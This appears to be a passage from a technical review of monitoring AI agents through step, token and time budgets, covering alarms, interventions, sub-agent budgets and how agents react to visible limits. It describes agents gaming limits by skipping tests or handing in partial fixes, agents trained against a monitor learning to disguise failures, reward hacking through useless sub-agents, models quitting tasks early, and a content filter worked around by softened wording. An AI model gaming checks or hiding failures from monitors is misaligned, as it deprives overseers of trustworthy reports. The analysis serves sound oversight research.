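A 15-day live trial at Meta split traffic evenly between sessions with and without the monitor. Sessions with the monitor used 5.3% fewer tokens, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. These gains are modest, but they were measured on real work against a control group. None of the reported measures covers whether the code was correct. When corrections failed, the most common reason was that the agent ignored them, which happened in 37% of the cases examined.

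*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) first tested a monitor that gave advice at fixed intervals. The agent used GPT-5-mini, and the monitor used the stronger GPT-5.2. Alone, the agent solved 145 of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. With advice every three steps, it solved 37 of the other 155 tasks, and with advice every 15 steps, it solved 22. At every interval tested, the agent still solved at least 88% of the tasks it had solved alone, so it lost at most 17. Some results would have changed on a second attempt even without advice, and the comparison does not separate these changes from the effect of the advice.

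The finished system, Cadence, has two levels of response. If the run is going reasonably well, Cadence lets the proposed step go ahead and gives the agent advice for later. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, Cadence discards the step and has the agent generate a new one. It waits longer before the next check if it only gave advice, and returns to the shortest interval if it discarded a step. With Cadence, one agent solved 76 more tasks out of 300, and another solved 47 more. This schedule of checks would also suit a run past its soft limit, which may need a closer look but not an interruption at every step.

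*The Intervention Paradox* and *Cadence* don't necessarily conflict. A stronger model can point out what is wrong, whereas a bare warning that failure is likely gives the agent nothing specific to fix. The agents in *Cadence* also worked on longer tasks, which gave them more time to benefit from advice.

Corrections based on fixed rules miss some failures. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) presents LivePlan, which gives advice when an agent skips a phase of the work, such as testing its patch, or keeps repeating steps without progress. Wang and colleagues tried LivePlan on their 300 tasks. Of these, 152 failed, and in 35 of the failures no rule had fired. The agents in those 35 runs had worked in an orderly way but had repaired the wrong code, repaired it wrongly or repaired only part of it.

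### Re-prompting in Agent Behavioral Contracts

Bhardwaj tested re-prompting after soft breaches in 1,980 sessions. The first of four experiments used seven models, and the other three used four of those seven. The agents acted as financial advisers on ten tasks, under a contract with 12 rules that a monitor could check. In one group, the prompt contained the rules. After a soft breach, the software had the model rewrite its reply, at most once per turn. The comparison group got neither the rules nor the re-prompting. GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven models, judged whether each reply complied.

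In the first experiment, agents with a contract averaged 6.15 soft breaches per six-turn session, and those without one averaged 0.10. Bhardwaj calls this a transparency effect, arguing that the contract reveals breaches that would otherwise stay invisible. But the 0.10 figure comes from applying the same rules to the comparison sessions afterwards, which should have revealed about six breaches per session if they were there. Either the two groups were scored differently, or the contract led to more breaches. Neither explanation supports the claim that contracts improve soft compliance.

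Better scores would not have shown that re-prompting works either, because the comparison agents never saw the rules. Having the rules in the prompt could have produced the difference by itself. The contract group did slightly better on hard rules, with average compliance of 97.3% against 96.1%, but that difference could also have come from seeing the rules.

Another experiment tested re-prompting alone by switching it off and keeping the rules. The average number of soft breaches stayed the same for all four models. For GPT-5.2, it was 6.07 both with and without re-prompting. Bhardwaj reports that reliability fell by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that score includes the recovery rate, which fell to nearly zero because there was no re-prompting to attempt recovery. The identical averages are also odd, because separate sessions with a language model rarely agree to two decimal places.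 These results give no evidence that re-prompting reduced breaches.

The remaining experiments extended the sessions to 12 turns and tested the agents with hostile prompts. Average compliance with hard rules stayed at 91% or higher for every model and type of attack.

Bhardwaj's software also detected every breach in 200 synthetic traces. These traces already contain the facts that the rules need, such as a field marking a reply as containing personal data, so the test doesn't show whether the software can recognise personal data in a real reply. It does show that the software applies its own rules consistently, as Bhardwaj acknowledges.

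Phrases such as "session termination" and "violated constraints" in messages to agents can set off a cloud provider's content filter. Bhardwaj found that the filter blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate sessions for this reason, and fixed the problem by softening the wording and switching to a less strict filter.

### Stopping at the alarm

Kumar and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the software had ended each desktop run at the first alarm from their monitor, CURA.

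| False-alarm rate | Output tokens saved | Tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| No stopping | 0% | 80.3% |
| 2% | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| 5% | 23.1% | 76.2% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 72.3% |
| 20% | 36.9% | 64.3% |

At the 10% false-alarm setting, stopping runs early saved 27% of the steps but lowered the success rate from 80.3% to 72.3%, because the software stopped a tenth of the runs that would have succeeded. Kumar and colleagues chose these thresholds on the same runs they used to measure the results, without the statistical guarantee of their calibrated alarms, so results on new runs could be somewhat worse.

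The strictest alarm provides most of the token savings. Moving from 2% to 10% saves another 10.6% of the tokens but loses four times as many solved tasks as the first 2% did.

At the study's prices, stopping runs is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth little. A solved task cost 8.5 cents on average and a failed one 31 cents, so 100 runs cost about $13. If cost falls in proportion to output tokens, the 10% setting saves about $3.70 per 100 runs and loses eight solutions, a saving of 46 cents per lost solution. The 2% setting saves about $1.40 per lost solution. If a solved task is worth more than that saving, it makes more sense to let the runs continue or find a better response than stopping.

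### Handing over to a stronger model

In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks with help available. When CURA raised an alarm, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screen. It then either gave the agent a short correction or cleared the agent's working history and made it plan again, at most twice per task. The alarm went off in 38 reruns, and 23 of the tasks succeeded.

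For comparison, the researchers also reran the failures with Claude Opus 5 planning from the start, and again 23 succeeded. The two methods solved 17 of the same tasks, and each solved six that the other did not. Calling in the stronger model only after an alarm therefore solved as many tasks as using it in every rerun, but used it in only 54% of them.

Neither result shows that the alarm chose good moments. Showing that would require a third group of reruns, in which the stronger model stepped in equally often but at random times. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge they did not run one. The random-timing test in *The Intervention Paradox* is a reason to take this omission seriously, though it involved a different agent and a cruder intervention.

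Some of the failed tasks would have succeeded on a second attempt even without help. Kumar and colleagues say that variation between runs could explain 13 of the changed outcomes in each group.

The 46 successful tasks that had set off the alarm were rerun, again with help available, to measure the harm to sound runs. Eight failed this time, two of them without any intervention. Overall, the number of solved tasks rose from 290 to 305 out of 361 (80.3% to 84.5%).

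That gain of 15 is probably too high. All 70 failures got another chance to succeed, but 244 of the 290 successes kept their old results and had no chance to fail. If 13 of the 23 rescues were luck, the other ten barely outweigh the eight losses. A fair test would run all 361 tasks again, with and without the stronger model. Even so, handing over looks better than stopping, which rescues nothing and loses every sound run it touches. (The two experiments used different thresholds, so their losses are not directly comparable.)

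### A tight budget on coding problems

Ye and Tan tested their resource contracts on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another ran tests and either approved the code or asked for a revision. Under the contract, each run had a budget of 50,000 tokens and a maximum of three rounds, and the prompts showed the agents how much they had used. Without the contract, a run had no token limit and could take up to six rounds.

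| | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract cut average token use by 90%, but the agents solved 37 problems instead of 42. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), meaning that a difference this large could fairly easily arise by chance. The best estimate is still a loss of seven percentage points.

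The p-value is consistent with the agents solving eight problems only without the contract and three only with it. If so, the 95% confidence interval runs roughly from a loss of 16 points to a gain of two. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a loss of one solution in ten, which some teams couldn't accept. To show that a budget is harmless, researchers should state beforehand how large a loss would matter, then test enough problems to rule out a loss of that size.

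The experiment can't show which part of the contract saved the tokens, because the prompts, the token budget and the limit on rounds all changed together. The token budget probably had little direct effect, as the average run used only 7% of it. Most of the saving may have come from a few very long runs, which a limit on rounds would cut short. Without the contract, the standard deviation of token use was about 73,000, twice the average, which suggests that a few such runs accounted for much of the total.

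Another of Ye and Tan's experiments shows that a tight time limit can cause failures. With 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, an agent solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles, and 13 of the 15 failures were timeouts. With 90 seconds and more reasoning, it solved 86%. In a third experiment, on 24 crisis-communication tasks, limits helped in one run. The agent without them kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it, while the agent with a contract finished.

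### Checking a token budget before the call

Software can count a call's tokens only after the call ends, so an agent can overshoot a token limit. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, a runaway agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it.

The software can prevent this by checking the worst case before each call. If 5,000 tokens remain and the next prompt contains 3,500, the software can limit the answer to 1,500. Microsoft's TokenOps, a tool for controlling what agent runs cost, does this check and either shortens the allowed answer or halts the run when the next call might not fit. But a shortened answer may break off in the middle of a tool request, so an agent near its limit needs enough tokens in reserve to finish properly.

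TokenOps also responds in stages. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model or trims the prompt. At the full budget, it halts the run until an operator resumes it. Switching to a cheaper model makes sense when money is the problem, but if the run is long because the task is too hard for the agent, a weaker model is likely to make things worse.

### Budgets across sub-agents

An agent can often create sub-agents and give them parts of its task. If each starts with a fresh budget, the run as a whole can exceed the original limit. Ye and Tan therefore require that the budgets an agent hands out never add up to more than its own.

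Suppose a parent agent has 100,000 tokens and spends 20,000 on a plan. It keeps 10,000 for combining the results, which leaves 70,000 for three sub-agents, and it might give them 30,000, 25,000 and 15,000. If the first finishes after using 18,000, the unused 12,000 go back to the parent, which can pass them to a sub-agent that needs more. If the parent had instead told each sub-agent that 80,000 tokens remained, the run could have used 260,000.

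Ye and Tan's software kept to this rule in all 50 trials of a system with three agents. This suggests that the code works, but the result is expected, because the software blocks any allocation larger than what the parent has. The rule limits what agents allocate to each other, and their actual use can still exceed those allocations. An overrun of 16,000 tokens, like the runaway agent's, would use up the whole reserve in the example and another 6,000 tokens.

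The same rule should apply to step limits. If an agent with a limit of 40 steps can create four sub-agents with 40 steps each, the run can reach 200 steps, and more if the sub-agents create their own. Step counts from the reference runs must also include sub-agents' steps, or the limit will be too low for runs that delegate work. Time limits are different because sub-agents working in parallel can all use the same ten minutes. Each can inherit the full time remaining, but none should get a later deadline than its parent.

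AWS likewise advises developers to pass the remaining time and tokens to each sub-agent, and warns them not to assume this happens automatically. In AWS's own workflow tool, the developer has to include the remaining budget in the inputs to the sub-agent's workflow.

### One account for the whole run

Many companies limit spending per API key, the credential that a program presents when it calls a model. Hundreds of runs may share a key, and a run may use several keys. When a key reaches its monthly limit, the software blocks whichever run makes the next call, though the run that spent the money may have finished weeks earlier. As Microsoft explains, every call therefore needs to carry the run's identifier, including those from sub-agents in other programs.

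A shared run identifier is not enough to enforce a limit if each program keeps its own count. Microsoft found this bug in a test system where a research agent passed its results to a second agent that summarised them. Both agents used the same identifier for a run with a $2 limit, but each started counting from zero, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft fixed this by having both agents read and update one shared record.

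A shared record can still be out of date. By default, TokenOps checks a local copy before each call and updates the shared record afterwards, which is fast but lets agents in different programs overspend briefly. Reading the shared record before every call is stricter but adds a short network delay. Even then, two agents may both see that $0.10 remains and each start a $0.10 call, unless the software reserves the money before the call begins.

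The record of what a run has used must also carry over when the system responds to an alarm. If a stronger model takes over at step 41 under a new run identifier, the step count restarts at zero, and a hard limit meant to end the run at step 200 will instead end it at step 240.

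## How agents behave when they know the limit

A calibrated step limit works only while new runs resemble the reference runs. An agent that knows the limit may change how it works to stay within it, so its runs may no longer resemble them. The meaning of the step count therefore depends on whether the agent is unaware of the limit, sees it during the run, or was trained on the monitor's verdicts.

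### Agents that don't know the limit

If the limit exists only in the monitor, the agent takes as many steps as it would have taken anyway. Kumar and colleagues' monitor works this way and leaves the agent's prompts unchanged. The step counts are then comparable to those from the reference runs, provided that those agents could not see a limit either.

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave hard research questions to an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro and capped the number of calls to each of its two tools, a search engine and a page reader.

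| Cap per tool | Agent sees the cap | Correct answers | Searches | Pages read | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | no | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | no | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the cap from 30 to 100 added only half a search per question on average, because the agent usually stopped on its own after reaching an apparent answer or getting stuck.

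### Agents that see the limit

Budget-aware prompting puts the limit, or the amount left, in the model's input. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it on single questions in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*. In one example, GPT-4o-mini answered an arithmetic question in 258 tokens without a budget. It used 86 tokens with a limit of fewer than 50 in the prompt, but 157 with a limit of fewer than 10. Han and colleagues call this rebound "token elasticity" and suggest that a model doesn't follow a budget it can't meet. When the model first estimated a reasonable budget for each question, token use fell by 67% on average, and accuracy dropped by less than three percentage points.

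Developers have since trained models to follow budgets. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for predicting its own token budget and then keeping to it, and cites two earlier methods whose models could match a given budget. Anthropic's token countdown works with several of its models, including Claude Fable 5. The company warns that if the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. GPT-4o-mini overshot an impossible budget, whereas these models may do less work. Unfinished work is harder for a monitor to detect than an overshoot because it doesn't show up in the token count.

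A visible limit can also make runs longer. In the table above, the agent that could see its cap of 10 made 8% more searches than the one that couldn't, read almost twice as many pages and cost 31% more. It also answered more questions correctly. The prompt told it to "make the best use of the available resources", which probably explains some of the extra work. Liu and colleagues emphasize that the informed agent with a cap of 10 matched the uninformed one with a cap of 100 while making 40% fewer searches. But the lower cap accounts for the reduction, since the uninformed agent with a cap of 10 searched even less.

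Other agents leave most of a visible budget unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed two research agents that could check their remaining tokens, computing power and time at any moment. Both spent less than half of their budget for model calls. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected its paper again.

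To pace itself, an agent has to know how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models could estimate this in four environments. They recorded runs without telling the agents about a budget, then replayed each run up to a given turn and asked the same model how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the estimates were too low more often than too high. In failed runs, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after consuming 60% of the resources they would eventually use, and they usually recognized the failure only in the last fifth of the run. An owner should therefore be sceptical when an agent asks for a few more steps. A declaration that the task is impossible deserves more attention, because stopping runs at that point would have saved 28%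 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Suppose the agent behind the 19 bug-fixing runs sees a limit of 40 steps. Three of those runs took 44, 58 and 95 steps. The agent might shorten the first by skipping a file it didn't need, the second by leaving out the final tests, and the third by handing in half a fix. All 19 runs would comply and the monitor would raise no alarms, even though two of the results were worse. A run that ended at step 39 would no longer be reassuring. An engineer can look for this by checking whether runs bunch up just below the limit. None of the original 19 runs ended between steps 37 and 43.

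To choose a budget, Anthropic recommends measuring token use on typical tasks without one, then starting at the 99th percentile. This is sensible because token use in runs with a visible budget already reflects the developer's guess. An alarm for agents that see the countdown needs separate reference runs, recorded with the countdown on. If the limit is mainly meant to detect failing runs, it is better not to show it to the agent in advance. The agent can still learn of it at step 41, when the software asks for a progress report, because the count has already flagged the run by then.

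### Agents that stop too early

An agent may also act on a limit that nobody has set. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the new model behind the company's coding agent, Devin, kept track of its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Its estimates of the remaining room were precise but consistently too low. When it seemed to expect the window to run out, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room left. Engineers call this behaviour "context anxiety".

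Instructions at the start of the prompt didn't prevent this behavior, so Cognition repeated them at the end. Enabling a million-token context window but using only 200,000 tokens worked better, and the model then behaved as if it had room to spare. Step limits could work similarly. The prompt would give a generous budget, and the monitor would check a lower soft limit that the agent isn't told about. Reaching the lower limit should trigger a report or a review, since ending the run there would make the budget in the prompt false.

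Anthropic also found that Sonnet 4.5 stopped early, and summarizing the history did not fix this. Its engineers had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with notes on the work so far. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5 with the same surrounding software, so the resets were no longer needed. A team that changes models should therefore retest whether its agents stop early, just as it recalibrates its thresholds.

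Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves disks between three pegs. All the puzzles fitted within the models' token limits, but six models sometimes wrote that a solution would take too much space. The share of failures in which a model gave up for this reason ranged from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. After accounting for the model and the number of disks, answers containing such statements were correct 15 percentage points less often than answers without them, and correct answers containing them were 54% longer than other correct answers. The statements may not have caused all of these differences, since a model may be more likely to write them when it is already struggling.

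Igbinedion and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions without complaints. On puzzles with seven disks, a size left out of the training, the rate of complaints fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from one puzzle in 30 (3.3%) to two (6.7%). The model had no tools for these puzzles, so the figures may not apply to agents doing long tasks.

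### Training on the monitor's verdicts

A developer can go further and reward the agent during training for runs that the monitor approves. Elkoussy and Perez did this with AgentLTL, using the share of rules a run satisfies, weighted by importance, as the main part of the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, on 300 tasks with artificial arithmetic tools. The model attempted each task 16 times, and the training method reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average. The reward was

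0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × correctness + 0.25 × e⁻ᵈ,

where d measures how far the run's tool calls differ from those of a model solution. Each added or missing call increases d by 1. A run with the right answer and one needless call would thus earn about 0.84 instead of 1, even if it broke no rule.

The table compares the model before and after training on tasks it had not seen.

| Test tasks | Number | Correct answers | Compliance | Tool calls per run |
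|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar procedures, new values | 83 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.56 → 0.85 | 5.1 → 5.0 |
| New procedures | 39 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.63 → 0.80 | 6.3 → 5.8 |
| New tool names | 39 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.65 → 0.77 | 5.2 → 5.7 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.56 → 0.78 | 50.5 → 9.1 |

This is the best case for training on verdicts. Compliance and accuracy both rose, even on new procedures, so the model had apparently learned something about following procedures in general. On the three smaller sets, the number of calls barely changed, and the gains came from making them in a better order. On the full benchmark, the untrained model got stuck in loops, and training largely stopped this. A limit based on the untrained model's average of 50 calls would be too high to be useful for the trained model.

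The experiment's reward depended partly on getting the right answer, so these figures don't show what effect the compliance score would have had alone. None of the rules limited resources, and the study covers only one small model.

Kumar and colleagues recommend never training an agent against its own monitor. Their results come from an agent with no incentive to avoid the alarm. An agent with that incentive could write fewer tokens, avoid phrases such as "not working" and keep its runs short. Its failures would then look like the quick, quiet ones their monitor already misses. They did not test this, but they cite research showing that a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning can learn to disguise what it is doing.

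Training agents on counts has produced this kind of result before. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a failure called pseudo-parallelism, in which the main agent learns to start sub-agents that do nothing useful when the reward includes a simple bonus for parallel work.

The two positions concern different types of rule. Most of AgentLTL's rules describe the work itself, such as which tool must come before which. An agent can satisfy "search before answering" only by searching, though it may search badly. A step limit restricts the length of a run, which often accompanies failure, but an agent can stop early without fixing the underlying problem. Developers can therefore reasonably train on the procedure and the result, but they should leave the step limit out of the reward if they want to keep using it to detect failures.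 A developer who mainly wants cheap runs may reward short ones, but will then need another way to detect failures.

Runs can also get shorter when training doesn't reward shorter runs. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a research system in which a main agent hands questions to sub-agents. The only team reward was for a correct final answer, but a judge decided which sub-agents deserved credit for it. Compared with training in which every sub-agent shared the credit, accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points, and the longest chain of steps that had to run in sequence became 24.5% shorter.

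### Ten large steps or forty small ones

Suppose two agents fix the same bug under a limit of 20 steps. Agent A makes four tool calls in each of 10 steps, and agent B makes one call in each of 40 steps. They make the same 40 calls and produce the same fix, but only A complies with the contract as written.

That verdict on B may make sense if the limit is meant to save money. Suppose each call and its result add 1,000 tokens to the history, and the software resends the whole history at every step. A's model then reads 4,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 180,000 tokens of history, and B's reads 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 780,000. (Discounts for repeated input narrow the price difference.) Anthropic's countdown counts each token only once, so by that measure both agents have used 40,000.

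If the limit is meant to catch failing runs, B's breach is weak evidence of failure unless the reference runs came from an agent that works like B. B may be the more careful of the two, because it sees each result before making the next call. It also gives the software 40 chances to intervene, while A gives it ten. B did break the contract, but the contract should have given each agent its own limit or used a unit that doesn't depend on how an agent groups its calls.

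The size of a step can vary within a single run. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 made more parallel calls early in its context window than near the end. Elkoussy and Perez report that some models batch calls that should happen in sequence when a procedure gets long, which lowers the step count but breaks the procedure. Reasoning can also make a step larger. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a study of small models, 102 of 200 sessions run without summarizing ended because one turn's reasoning used up the rest of the window. At the last successful turn, the prompt typically took up about 18,000 of 49,000 tokens, leaving about 31,000 that a single step could use.

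Moving work to sub-agents hides it more thoroughly. Wu and colleagues count a call that starts several sub-agents as one step of the main agent, so they also report the total steps across all agents and the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Suppose the main agent takes 10 steps, one of which starts three sub-agents that take 8, 12 and 20 steps in parallel. The total is 50 steps and the critical path is 10 + 20 = 30. Dividing the total by the critical path gives a speedup of 1.7. A fourth sub-agent that wasted 20 steps would raise the speedup to 2.3 without lengthening the critical path, so the useless work would make the system look more efficient.

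Even the critical path has no single definition. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers in parallel, leaves out the calls that plan the work and combine the results, while Wu and colleagues include the main agent's tool calls.

Here is how several measures change when an agent does the same work differently:

| Measure | Fewer, larger steps | Work moved to parallel sub-agents |
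|---|---|---|
| Main agent's steps | falls | falls |
| Steps of all agents | falls | about the same |
| Critical path | falls | falls |
| New tokens, all agents | about the same | rises somewhat, because of instructions and reports |
| Elapsed time | falls if calls run in parallel | falls |
| Effects, such as files changed or messages sent | the same | the same |

Total tokens are the best measure to pair with a step limit, as long as the count includes every sub-agent. The spending cap that Avilla describes includes sub-agents because it covers every thread in a session. A monitor can also track tokens per step. If an agent's step counts fall after a change but its total tokens don't, the agent is probably packing the same work into larger steps.

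Limits on tokens, steps or time can all miss an agent that writes a short script to change a thousand files, because this takes one step, few tokens and perhaps a second. Only a count of effects would catch it, but that count would miss an agent that reads the same file repeatedly for eleven days.
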